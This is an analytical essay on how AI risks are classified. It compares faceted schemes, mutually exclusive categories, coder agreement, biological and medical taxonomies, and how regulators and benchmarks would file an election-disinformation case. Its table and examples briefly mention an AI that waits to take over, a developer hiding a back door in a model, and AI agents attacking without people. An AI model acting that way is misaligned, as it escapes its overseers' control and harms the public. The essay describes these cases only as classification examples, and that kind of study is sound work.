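The table below applies each version to three cases. The entries for the first draft follow the team's conversion table.

| Case | Yampolskiy's grid | First draft | After the first trial | Final version |
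|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news for political gain | On purpose | External, intentional | Human, intentional | Human, intentional |
| AI that waits to take over | Independently | Internal, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, intentional |
| Cosmic ray flips a bit | Environment | External, environmental | Environmental, unintentional | Other, unintentional |

The second row shows the most important repair. Yampolskiy's grid has no separate place for risks that are both caused by AI and intentional, even though they are central to many people's worries about advanced AI. In the final data, the team coded 51% of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals this way.

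The timing axis carried over almost unchanged, but its categories are not clear-cut. Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the MIT team took it to mean use by end users and not just by developers. Developers also keep retraining and updating models after release, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, so an update can introduce a flaw into a system already in use. For self-improving AI, Yampolskiy suggested that it might make more sense to ask whether the system had already reached advanced capabilities.

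### Two recent schemes

*RiskNet*, the dataset of AI incidents from the news, combines axes from different sources. Its four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) come from the European Union's AI Act. Its eight causal types and its seven domains, which are divided into 25 subdomains, come from the MIT taxonomies. Each incident gets one risk level, one causal type and one or more domains.

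Because an incident can have several domains, an annotator could file the election case under both misinformation and malicious use, whereas the MIT coders had to pick one. If each incident had exactly one domain, there would be 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 combinations. Allowing one or more of the seven domains gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 options instead of seven, so 17 labels produce 4 × 8 × 127 = 4,064 combinations. The drawback is that incidents can be counted twice, which a single tree avoids.

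*RiskNet* covers 54,386 incidents, too many to label by hand, so the team trained a language model to label them. For the training and test data, another model proposed labels for 2,285 incidents, two experts independently reviewed each one, and a third settled their disagreements. The two experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Both started from the same proposed labels, which may have raised their agreement.

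On the test incidents, the model that labelled the full dataset was correct 94% of the time on the timing axis, 80% on entity, 78% on intent and 54% on risk level.

The accuracy for timing probably overstates how well the model did. News reports mostly cover systems that people already use, so a model could get a high accuracy by nearly always answering "post-deployment". The model's F1 score for timing, which here seems to weight rare and common values equally, was only 0.34. The poor result for risk level may instead come from the AI Act assigning its levels to uses of AI systems, while an annotator has to apply them to incidents.

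These figures also show an advantage of facets. If the model gets an incident's risk level wrong, its causal type can still be right, and a researcher who doesn't trust the risk levels can ignore them. In a tree that split incidents by risk level first, the same mistake would put the incident in the wrong branch.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses axes for a different purpose, which is to choose countermeasures. The scheme has seven of them, which Chin calls dimensions:

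| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together |
| Polarity | One agent or several |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or one with feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to third parties |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

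These 15 labels allow 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. For most values, Chin lists measures that should help against any risk with that value. Intentional risks call for checks on who the customers are and efforts to disrupt malicious use, while unintentional ones call for accountability and studying the causes of past failures. For risks with feedback and cascades, Chin recommends methods that analyse a whole system instead of one component at a time. A company facing an unfamiliar risk could therefore use the risk's values to find some reasonable first steps, even if nobody has written a plan for that risk.

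Chin applies the scheme to six risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. Cyberattacks have the same profile except for entity, where Chin writes "variable" because AI agents might carry out an attack without people. A cyberattack by humans would therefore have the same seven values as a biological attack, even though vaccines help only against the biological attack. Chin recognises that risks with similar values can arise in very different ways, and draws a separate step-by-step diagram for each of the six. The dimensions are useful for general measures, but they can't replace an axis for the kind of harm.

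Some of the values are also questionable. Chin defines an internalised risk as one that mainly affects people directly involved in the activity, and classifies CBRN weapons as internalised. But most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making or using the pathogen. By Chin's definition, CBRN weapons seem to belong with environmental harm, which Chin classifies as external.

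### What facets cost

Multiplying axes produces combinations that nothing fits, and authors are tempted to fill the empty cells anyway. For example, Yampolskiy fills the cell for environmental causes before deployment with the alien signal and an AI that emerges when someone runs unused DNA as computer code.

The usual reply is that nobody has to list the combinations in advance, so the empty ones take up no space. Rare combinations can also be informative. In an earlier version of the MIT data, drawn from 65 frameworks, only 2% of the risks were human, intentional and pre-deployment. Such risks are possible, since a developer could hide a back door in a model before its release. The small share reflects what has been written about, and Slattery and colleagues suggest that these risks deserve more attention. Someone still has to judge which combinations are impossible and which have been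 neglected.

Axes may also be correlated, so that knowing a risk's value on one helps predict its value on another. In the same 65-framework version, 39% of risks were classified as human and 34% as intentional. If the two axes were independent, about 0.39 × 0.34 = 13% of risks would be both, but about 23% were. The 27 combinations therefore carry less information than they would if the axes were independent.

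Related axes aren't always a fault. Doctors record both height and weight, even though the two are related. An axis becomes redundant when the definition of a value on another axis already determines where a risk falls on it. In the current MIT data, 81% of the risks in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have a human cause, and only 1% are unintentional, as expected, since fraud is deliberate by definition. For privacy, 26% of risks have a human cause and 60% an AI cause, so the entity label adds information. A designer can reduce the redundancy by keeping intent out of the definitions of harms. The MIT team didn't fully do this, because it kept a domain for malicious actors.

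Facets also give no single order for a shelf or a printed list. Ranganathan had to impose one, which Stiles, of the Library of Parliament in Ottawa, describes as a progression of concreteness. The Colon Classification shelves the book on tuberculosis with other books on the lungs, so X-rays become a "distributed relative", a subject whose books are scattered across the shelves. A database user can sort by lungs or by X-rays, so this is mainly a problem for people who print a checklist.

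More axes also mean more work for each item. An MIT coder has to choose an entity, an intent, a timing and a subdomain, whereas someone using a simple list of harms makes only one choice. A tree that recorded all four properties would also need four choices, but its designer can leave out a question in the branches where it makes no sense. In a faceted scheme, coders have to enter something on every axis.

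Of the 42 values in Chin's summary table, nine are "variable", which is meant for dimensions that are not specifically relevant to a risk. In practice, it also covers cases where either value is possible, such as a cyberattack by humans or by AI. The paper is also inconsistent about gradual loss of control, in which people slowly hand over their jobs and decisions to AI. The discussion gives this risk's competency and order as "variable", but the summary table gives them as "competent" and "first-order". Two of the seven values therefore differ, even though a single author profiled only six risks. Separate values for "either" and "not relevant" would probably have helped, as would a second coder. *RiskNet* used two experts and a third to break ties, but only for about 4% of its incidents.

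Finally, combinations are hard to talk about. A minister can remember "election disinformation" more easily than "misinformation, human, intentional, post-deployment", and the class number for tuberculosis is awkward to read aloud. The Colon Classification reached seven editions, but its users are mainly libraries in India, while Dewey's scheme spread around the world. This is weak evidence that awkward notation discourages use, because many other things affect which scheme a library adopts.

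Designers can deal with much of this by naming the combinations that people discuss most. Yampolskiy gave each path a letter, and Chin uses familiar names such as "cyber offense" for whole profiles. Writers can then call the operator's work "election disinformation" in a press release while the database keeps all four labels.

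## Mutually exclusive and exhaustive categories, and how to test for them

Categories are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive (MECE) when every case gets exactly one value on each axis. A minister can call the operator's work "election disinformation" without such categories, but a database needs them to count such cases properly. People often confuse this property with the absence of overlaps in a whole tree, or with whether different people sort items in the same way.

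### The two conditions

Let S be the set of items, and let the categories C₁, …, Cₖ be subsets of S. The categories are mutually exclusive if Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j, meaning that no item is in two categories. They are collectively exhaustive if C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ = S, meaning that every item is in at least one. If both conditions hold, every item is in exactly one category, and the categories form a partition of S.

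Categories can be exhaustive but not mutually exclusive, or the reverse. "Harms to users" and "harms to non-users" cover every harm to a person, but a single data leak can hurt both groups. Exhaustiveness also depends on the set of harms being classified. A list that covers every harm from chatbots may have no category for injuries from a robot knocking someone over.

The leaves of a tree must all be mutually exclusive. They will be if every split is exclusive, because any two leaves separate at some split, and an item in both would have to follow two branches there. But one bad split can make leaves overlap, and it does the most damage near the top. If the top level has both "malicious use" and "misinformation", with no rule about intent, every deliberate falsehood fits both branches, however carefully the designer defines the finer categories.

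In a faceted scheme, categories need to be mutually exclusive only within each axis. The election case is both "misinformation" and "intentional", which is fine because the two labels are on different axes. If every item has exactly one harm and exactly one intent, it also has exactly one combination of the two, so the combinations are mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

Agreement between coders shows how consistently people apply the categories, which is a separate matter from whether the categories overlap. "Intentional" and "unintentional" can't overlap, yet two coders who read a vague news report may still disagree about which applies. People can also agree on how to apply categories that do overlap. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes and matched the author's choice every time, despite flagging four cases as ambiguous. When a model invents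 legal citations, for example, the mechanism fits the class for hallucination and the consequence fits the class for legal liability. The paper treats the perfect score as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but it seems to be better evidence that two experts resolved the ambiguities in the same way.

### When is a taxonomy finished?

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) proposes a method to replace ad hoc taxonomy design. It defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive values, so that every object has exactly one value on each dimension. Under this definition a taxonomy is a faceted scheme, though the paper doesn't call it one.

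In this method, the designer first decides what the taxonomy is for, then proposes dimensions, either by examining objects or by reasoning about the subject, and repeats this until a set of ending conditions holds. The demonstration starts with mobile calls, messaging and television, and separates them by whether the user interacts in real time and whether information flows both ways. Because both dimensions are new, the ending conditions require another round with more applications.

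The table groups their conditions by how someone could check them for a scheme of AI risks.

| Ending condition | Can someone check it for AI risks? |
|---|---|
| Every object has exactly one value on each dimension | Yes, by classifying a sample and looking for items with no value or several |
| The designer has examined all objects, or a representative sample | For the incidents in a database, yes; for possible risks, nobody knows the full set |
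| Every value has at least one object | Yes, by counting |
| No dimension, value or combination is a duplicate | Yes, by comparing definitions |
| The last round added no dimensions or values, and merged or split none | Only from the designer's records |
| The last round merged or split no objects | Only from the designer's records |
| The taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory | Partly, with a good deal of judgment |

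"Robust" here means that the dimensions separate the objects well enough to be of interest, and "explanatory" means that you can learn something useful about an object from its place in the taxonomy. To keep a taxonomy concise, Nickerson and colleagues suggest using five to nine dimensions. Chin's seven dimensions fit this range. The Causal Taxonomy's three fall below it, but that hardly makes them a worse choice.

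Counting the incidents in each category can reveal overlaps as well as gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, and 14 of its types of individual harm had no incidents. One of the empty types was "anxiety / distress". Another type in the same category, "emotional distress", had 36 incidents, and its description also mentions anxiety. The first type is probably empty because the second duplicates it.

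Under the ending conditions, if a value has no examples, the designer should find one or delete the value. This is reasonable for incidents, but a list of risks should sometimes include things that have not happened yet.

*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that only 48% of the taxonomy articles it reviewed made clear whether their categories were mutually exclusive, and only 37% made clear whether they were exhaustive. Nickerson and colleagues suggest that a designer could extend their method to merge several taxonomies, but they leave this for future research.

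### Four repairs and what they cost

An "other" category makes any list exhaustive. If a company's list had only privacy, discrimination and fraud, the election case would go under "other", together with power cuts and anything else the designer left out. The company could classify every case and still not notice a problem with elections. An "other" category also doesn't prevent overlaps, and, as in the Causal Taxonomy, it can mix items that have no category with items too vague to classify. Jiao and colleagues avoided mixing the two by leaving the individual harm blank for 112 incidents (8.4%) whose reports did not support a choice.

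A best-fit rule makes the coder choose between overlapping categories, and different rules can lead to different choices. Jiao and colleagues record the failure most directly involved in the harm, which in the election case would be the operator's malicious use. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses the category most prominent in the incident record, which would be misinformation if the record was mostly about the false articles. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) keeps the two most severe harms, and damage to the election would probably be one of them.

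When each incident is coded under only one category, the other categories that apply look rarer than they are. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded this as a reliability failure of the system. Nobody had confirmed the alarm before the police acted, but the counts leave out that failure. They would mislead a school that used them to decide whether it needed a human check.

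Multiple labels avoid this loss. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) lets annotators list every harm they find in an incident, and its specific harms are not meant to be mutually exclusive. The election case fits at least "electoral interference", under political and economic harms, and "information degradation", under societal and cultural harms. But, as with *RiskNet*'s domains, the totals no longer add up to the number of cases. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) applies 23,994 labels to 6,893 records of how people responded to AI incidents, or about 3.5 each. At that rate, a label that makes up 10% of all labels could appear in 35% of the records, so readers need to know whether a percentage is of labels or of records.

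The last repair is to split overlapping categories more finely. The designer can replace "misinformation" and "malicious use" with "misinformation only", "malicious use only" and "both", and put the election case under "both". Splitting k overlapping categories this way produces up to 2ᵏ − 1 new ones, the same formula as for *RiskNet*'s combinations of domains. Each new category has fewer cases, and coders have more boundaries to misjudge. Giving harm and intent separate axes is usually a better way to keep the same information.

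### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two coders put in the same category. But two people who guessed would also agree some of the time, especially if there were few categories. Cohen's kappa, the measure that the *RiskNet* team used, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. This table uses invented figures for two coders who each sorted the same 100 incidents.

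| | Coder B: malicious use | Coder B: misinformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malicious use | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Coder A: misinformation | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 35 + 45 = 80 of the 100 incidents, so Pₒ = 0.80. Coder A chose malicious use 40% of the time and Coder B 50% of the time. If they had chosen at random at these rates, both would have picked malicious use in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of cases and misinformation in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so Pₑ = 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

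The table also shows where A and B disagree, which kappa alone does not. Of the 20 disagreements, 15 are incidents that A called misinformation and B called malicious use. Perhaps B assumes bad intent when a report doesn't mention any. A written rule for such reports might remove most of the disagreement.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items belong in one category. Suppose, again with invented figures, that both coders call the same 90 of 100 incidents "post-deployment", and each calls a different five of the remaining ten "pre-deployment". They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports that kappa fell to 0.000 on some tasks because one annotator had chosen the common answer every time. A low kappa on a timing axis may therefore mean only that most incidents happen after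 deployment.

Studies with several coders often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and uses 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When coders can give a case more than one label, researchers can use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one coder labels the election case "misinformation" and "malicious use" and another labels it only "malicious use", the index is 1/2. The index does not correct for chance, so it is not directly comparable with kappa.

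### How well do coders of AI harms agree?

Abercrombie and colleagues measured agreement between annotators while designing their taxonomy, which has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Between February and April 2024, the working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and a purpose-built tool calculated alpha for each incident. The group used the results to find and rewrite unclear definitions. But the paper gives no value for alpha. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy at that point, and outsiders would probably agree less than people who wrote the definitions together.

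Few figures have been published for categories of AI harm. One of the closest tests comes from Jiao and colleagues, where two people independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, used the MIT project's 24 subdomains to code large companies' disclosures about AI risks, and had people check a sample of 500 passages. For *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), two doctoral researchers in law labelled the risks in Reddit posts about legal advice from AI. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a figure for a much narrower task, finding the causes of breakdowns in a service that runs AI models.

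| Source | What coders decided | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure mode | Alpha 0.67 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk | Kappa 0.43–0.72 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Which of 24 risks it acknowledges | Jaccard 0.48–0.64 |
| *Credible, Not Always Correct* | Which risks a post involves | Jaccard 0.36 |
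| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Which of four root causes applies | Kappa 0.89 |

The highest figure comes from a scheme with four technical categories and a rulebook that the team refined after a trial. This combination may work well, but the studies differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. Jiao and colleagues cite a common convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The alpha for their harm categories is in the tentative range, and the alpha for their failure modes is at the bottom of it.

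Disagreement about the boundary between two categories can affect a study's main finding. Jiao and colleagues' coders had particular trouble separating violations of contextual norms, such as putting an adult chatbot in front of children, from failures to comply with rules and regulations. These categories contain 398 and 227 incidents respectively, together 47% of the total. Violation of contextual norms is the most common failure mode in the data, but another pair of coders might have found a much smaller lead. The team rightly calls its findings on failure modes provisional.

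Saeri and colleagues, several of whom built the MIT taxonomy, describe its subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, but the subdomains seem not to meet that goal. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort an earlier version of the repository into the seven broader domains. The model matched the human coders 83% of the time. The researchers found that many of the mismatched risks could reasonably go in either domain, and concluded that the categories are not mutually exclusive.

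In one of their examples, a single risk description covers three harms that AI-generated content can spread: false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The MIT coders put it under discrimination and the model put it under misinformation. Both choices are defensible, and better categories would not help because the item itself needs to be split.

Coders may disagree because items are vague, definitions are unclear or categories really overlap, and agreement figures don't separate these causes. A more direct test is to let coders mark every category whose definition fits an item, even if the final scheme will allow only one. The share of items with two or more marks shows how far the categories are from exclusive, and the share with none shows how far they are from exhaustive. The researchers can then read those items to see whether the categories or the item descriptions are at fault.

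### One flaw, several classes

Computer security researchers had the same difficulty decades earlier. They wanted each software vulnerability to have one place in a taxonomy, so that they could count the known flaws of each kind and decide where to put their effort. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) tested three existing schemes on two security flaws. Under every scheme, they could classify each flaw in more than one way, depending on the viewpoint and the level of abstraction (how closely the classifier looked at the system).

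Suppose a program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens it. If an attacker swaps the file between the two steps, the program may overwrite something it should protect. The flaw can be described from the program's side, as a file that changed after the check, or from the operating system's side, as another process being able to interrupt two steps that should have been one. Both descriptions are accurate, and further investigation of the flaw won't rule out either.

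AI incidents can likewise be classified from several viewpoints. When a lawyer files a court document with invented citations, an engineer sees a hallucination, the law firm sees a missing check, and the court sees misconduct. More careful definitions won't settle which class is right unless they specify whose viewpoint the coder should take.

Bishop later dropped the requirement that each vulnerability belong to a single class. *Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006), which he co-wrote, classifies a vulnerability by the conditions that must hold for it to exist, so a vulnerability can belong to several classes without ambiguity. This works because each condition is in effect an axis with two exclusive and exhaustive values, "holds" and "does not hold". Any scheme with multiple labels can be rewritten this way, as long as coders answer yes or no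 for every label and don't just tick the first few that come to mind.

### Categories without sharp borders

Some psychologists would doubt that sharp definitions suit human categories. When Eleanor Rosch asked people in the 1970s to rate examples of categories, they rated robins as much better examples of birds than penguins. Rosch argued that people organise many categories around typical cases rather than lists of necessary conditions, a view that became known as prototype theory. "Misinformation" may be such a category. A false article about a candidate is a typical case, a misleading headline above a true story is less typical, and people may reasonably disagree about satire.

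A category can have a sharp border even if some members are more typical than others. A penguin is an atypical bird but still entirely a bird. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman later found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has a sharp definition. So we can't conclude from typicality ratings alone that a category lacks a sharp border, although many harm categories probably do lack one.

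People who report and count incidents need a cut-off even when a category has no sharp boundary. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so a provider must decide whether each incident is serious. Jiao and colleagues define a child as anyone under 18. People don't change much on the day they turn 18, but without a shared cut-off, two teams could not compare their totals.

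Analysts can leave borderline cases out of a count without discarding them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ask analysts to specify in their question who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Their software separates incidents that match every part of the question from those that match only some. If the question concerns teenagers, a similar case involving an adult is a partial match. Only full matches are counted, but if partial matches greatly outnumber them, the analyst has reason to reconsider the criteria.

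## Why the right classification depends on its purpose

An analyst who monitors harm to teenagers and one who monitors elections will ask different questions and count different incidents. Biologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1930s about whether one classification could still be the right one, with all others being rearrangements of it for convenience.

### General and special classifications

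The British botanist John Gilmour (1906–1986) thought that no single classification of living things could be ideal. As Stearn (1989) explains in *List of publications of John S. L. Gilmour*, Gilmour held that classifications exist mainly to be useful, so different purposes need different ones.

Gilmour distinguished general classifications, which serve many purposes, from special ones, which serve few. ISKO's *Purposefulness of classification* gives the example of a special classification that sorts rocks by weight, which helps you work out the cost of posting them and little else. "Mammal" belongs to a general classification of the kind Mill wanted, because a vet or zoologist who knows that an animal is a mammal can infer many other things about it.

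The mammal class is useful because its members' traits are correlated. Gilmour preferred classifications that captured as much of this correlation as possible. By his standard, "malicious use" is a fairly general category of AI risk. Most malicious uses have a human cause, and monitoring accounts helps against many of them. Because "human" and "intentional" overlap, a category that combines them is more useful, even though the two axes are less informative as a pair.

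In 1939 Gilmour and J. W. Gregor proposed a vocabulary for alternative groupings. They used "deme" for any group of closely related individuals and added a prefix to show the basis of the group. Members of a topodeme share a place, members of an ecodeme share a habitat, and members of a gamodeme can interbreed. The same plant could belong to a deme of each kind, much as a risk has a value on each axis of a faceted scheme. Stearn reports that the vocabulary had no notable effect on how taxonomists worked.

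### Can several classifications be equally real?

Gilmour's view leaves open whether useful groups are also real. The philosopher John Dupré thinks they can be. He claims that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world" (quoted in Wilson, *Promiscuous Realism*, 1996). Dupré calls this position promiscuous realism. It is realist because the groups reflect real properties of things, and promiscuous because no one set of groups has priority.

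Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family because of features such as their flowers. A cook has good reason to keep garlic and lilies apart, since some lilies are poisonous. Both groupings rest on facts about the plants. In a simpler example from the philosopher Henry Taylor, one person groups children by height and another by what they can eat. Anita is short, Polly is tall, and both eat meat, so only the person who groups by diet puts them together, but neither person has made a mistake.

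Monists, who think that one classification is privileged, reply that some groups exist whether or not anyone finds them useful. Ghiselin (2005), in *Taxonomy as the Organization of Knowledge*, argues that *Homo sapiens* is an individual, in the broad sense of a particular thing, rather than a class. Anything with the right properties belongs to a class, but something belongs to an individual only by being part of it, as a branch is part of a tree. On this view, biologists cannot choose a species' members to suit a purpose. For example, an animal on another planet that looked exactly like a horse would not be a horse, because it would not be descended from horses. Ghiselin also warns against confusing scientific knowledge with "the organization of tools used in work", which suggests how a monist could answer the cook.

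This is a strong argument about species, but it doesn't apply to AI risks. A false article counts as misinformation because of its properties, whatever its origin, so misinformation is a class in Ghiselin's sense.

Monists also have a practical worry that if every group of biologists has its own taxonomy, the groups may no longer understand each other. People who want one shared taxonomy of AI risks worry about much the same thing. Giving each branch of biology a single taxonomy could limit the confusion. In *Promiscuous realism: reply to Wilson* (1996), Dupré objects that ecologists study how very different organisms interact, so they would need the taxonomies of several branches at once. A regulator who reads reports from both engineers and election officials is in a similar position.

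### Crocodiles, lizards and birds

A long dispute among biologists, beginning in the 1960s, tests these positions. Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall similarity, while cladists, who followed Hennig, grouped them by descent. The *Obituary of J. S. L. Gilmour* traces the pheneticists' methods, known as numerical taxonomy, in Britain to *The New Systematics* (1940), the book that first brought Gilmour's ideas to a wide audience of biologists.

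A pheneticist lists many traits, records which organisms have them, and counts the matches. Here is a tiny version with six traits:

| Trait | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales over most of the body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teeth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Walks on four legs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wings | No | No | Yes |
| Warm-blooded | No | No | Yes |
| Heart with four chambers | No | Yes | Yes |

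The crocodile matches the lizard on five of the six traits, a similarity of 5/6 ≈ 0.83, and the bird on only one, or 1/6 ≈ 0.17. A pheneticist would therefore group the crocodile with the lizard, as most people do when they call both reptiles.

Cladists group crocodiles with birds because the two have a more recent common ancestor than either has with lizards. To work this out, cladists ignore most similarities. Crocodiles and lizards both have scales because the ancestor of all three animals had them, so scales can't show which lineage split off first. The four-chambered heart is better evidence, because crocodiles and birds probably inherited it from an ancestor they don't share with lizards.

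The best argument for phenetics is that anyone can check its classifications by examining features such as a crocodile's scales. A classification by descent may change whenever someone revises the history, because nobody watched the lineages split. Overall similarity also tends to produce a general classification in Gilmour's sense. A zookeeper who knows only that an animal is a reptile can expect it to need outside heat, but would make serious mistakes by treating a crocodile as a kind of bird.

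Cladists answer that there is no overall similarity until someone chooses the traits to compare. If we add five traits that crocodiles and birds share and lizards lack, the crocodile now matches the lizard on 5 of 11 traits and the bird on 6 of 11, so it moves into the bird's group only because we added those traits. Pheneticists hoped to solve this by using many traits, but they still had to decide what counted as one trait, and feathers could count as one or twenty. Descent doesn't depend on such decisions, and it also explains why so many traits occur together.

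Cladists largely won, helped by DNA, and most biologists now name groups by descent. This is good evidence that descent is the best basis for a general classification of organisms. A pluralist can accept that, because it still gives a zookeeper no reason to house crocodiles with birds. People who group AI risks by how similar their descriptions are must decide which similarities count, as pheneticists did, but their problem is worse because they have no line of descent to check the groups against.

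### What the classification of diseases leaves out

A monist might say that cause is the privileged basis for classifying diseases, and tuberculosis is the best example. The bacterium that causes it, which Robert Koch identified in 1882, can damage the lungs or swell the glands in the neck. These look like separate diseases, but drugs that kill the bacterium help with both. A doctor who classified only by symptoms would miss the shared cause and treatment.

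The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, groups diseases only partly by cause. Its tenth edition puts tuberculosis with the infectious diseases, but it puts most pneumonias, which are usually infections too, with diseases of the respiratory system. Pregnancy and childbirth have their own chapter.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star link the ICD's untidiness to the number of people who depend on it. Statisticians want categories that stay the same for decades so they can compare death rates. Doctors want categories that keep up with medicine, and insurers want to know what to pay for. The ICD is a compromise among these users, some of whom have had more influence than others.

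Its categories for accidents serve some users better than others. The tenth edition has separate categories for falls that involve wheelchairs, beds, chairs, playground equipment, stairs and ladders, but only one for contact with venomous snakes and lizards. The manager of a care home could learn a good deal from the figures on falls, but a health ministry in a country with several kinds of venomous snake could not use the figures on snakebite to decide which antivenoms to buy.

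Official death statistics also leave out information. A death certificate can list several conditions, but the main statistics use only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. If an old man falls from a ladder, breaks his hip and dies of pneumonia in hospital, the statistics record a fall. This is useful for preventing deaths, since without the fall he would not have broken his hip or caught pneumonia. But a hospital that used the same statistics to plan its pneumonia care would find too few cases.

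Work that has no category can go unrecorded, as Bowker and Star show in their account of nursing. Hospitals often included nursing in the price of the room, so their records showed little of what nurses did. A team at the University of Iowa drew up the Nursing Interventions Classification to change this, and it even includes using humour with patients. The new categories helped nurses show the value of their work, but also gave managers a way to monitor and time it. Likewise, if a company adopts a regulator's list of AI risks, some of its engineers' work may no longer appear in its reports because it matches nothing on the list.

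### One election, four users

The operator who writes false news before an election poses a different problem for each of four users of a risk classification. One is the EU regulator, who works with the AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Another is MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AILuminate benchmark tests how language models respond to dangerous requests. The other two are the AI Incident Database and the company whose model the operator used.

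| User | What it sorts | Where the election case goes | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulator | Uses of AI systems; separately, risks from the most capable models | Possibly high-risk use; harmful manipulation | Who has which legal duties |
| MLCommons | Responses to test prompts | Defamation, if the article smears a real person | Whether the response is a failure |
| AI Incident Database | Events | Several labels at once | What a search will find |
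| The company | Reports about its model | Abuse by an account holder | Which team must act |

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk uses. It requires only disclosure for some other uses and leaves most of the rest alone. The high-risk category includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but not tools that only help to organise a campaign.

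The word "intended" matters because the seller of a general-purpose chatbot probably did not intend it to sway elections. But under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, so the operator may count as a provider without having built anything. Under Article 50, people who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

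Classifying AI systems by use makes sense for a regulator who wants companies to take precautions, because a company can state a system's intended use before anyone is harmed. But Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the EU can amend its list of high-risk uses, so a system can change category without being modified.

A regulator learns little about a model from a tier based on use, because other people may use the same model for thousands of harmless things. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice lists four systemic risks that makers of the most capable ones should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest match for the election case because it includes deceiving large populations in ways that could undermine democracy. The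 Code also lists what is at stake, such as public health and fundamental rights, and the sources of systemic risk, such as a model's capabilities and propensities. Even one regulator dealing with one event therefore needs a category for the use and another for the model.

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, from 2024, has twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content, and specialised advice. Unlike an earlier MLCommons list, it has no category for elections. The operator's article falls under defamation if it accuses a real candidate of taking bribes, but may fit none of the twelve if it only gives the wrong polling day.

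A benchmark maker has good reason to prefer categories like defamation, because graders see only the text of a response. They can't tell from it what the user intended or whether anyone will publish it. A category that required these facts would be useless for the benchmark, even if it were important to a regulator.

An incident database has more of the facts about the event but may have none of the prompts. Its editors can't predict what users will ask, so recording several properties is better than picking one category. The AI Incident Database does this by applying its three taxonomies side by side. CSET's taxonomy, for example, has a field for the basis on which harm was distributed among people. Its distinction between actual and potential harm is useful for the election case, since the false articles certainly appeared but perhaps nobody knows whether they changed any votes.

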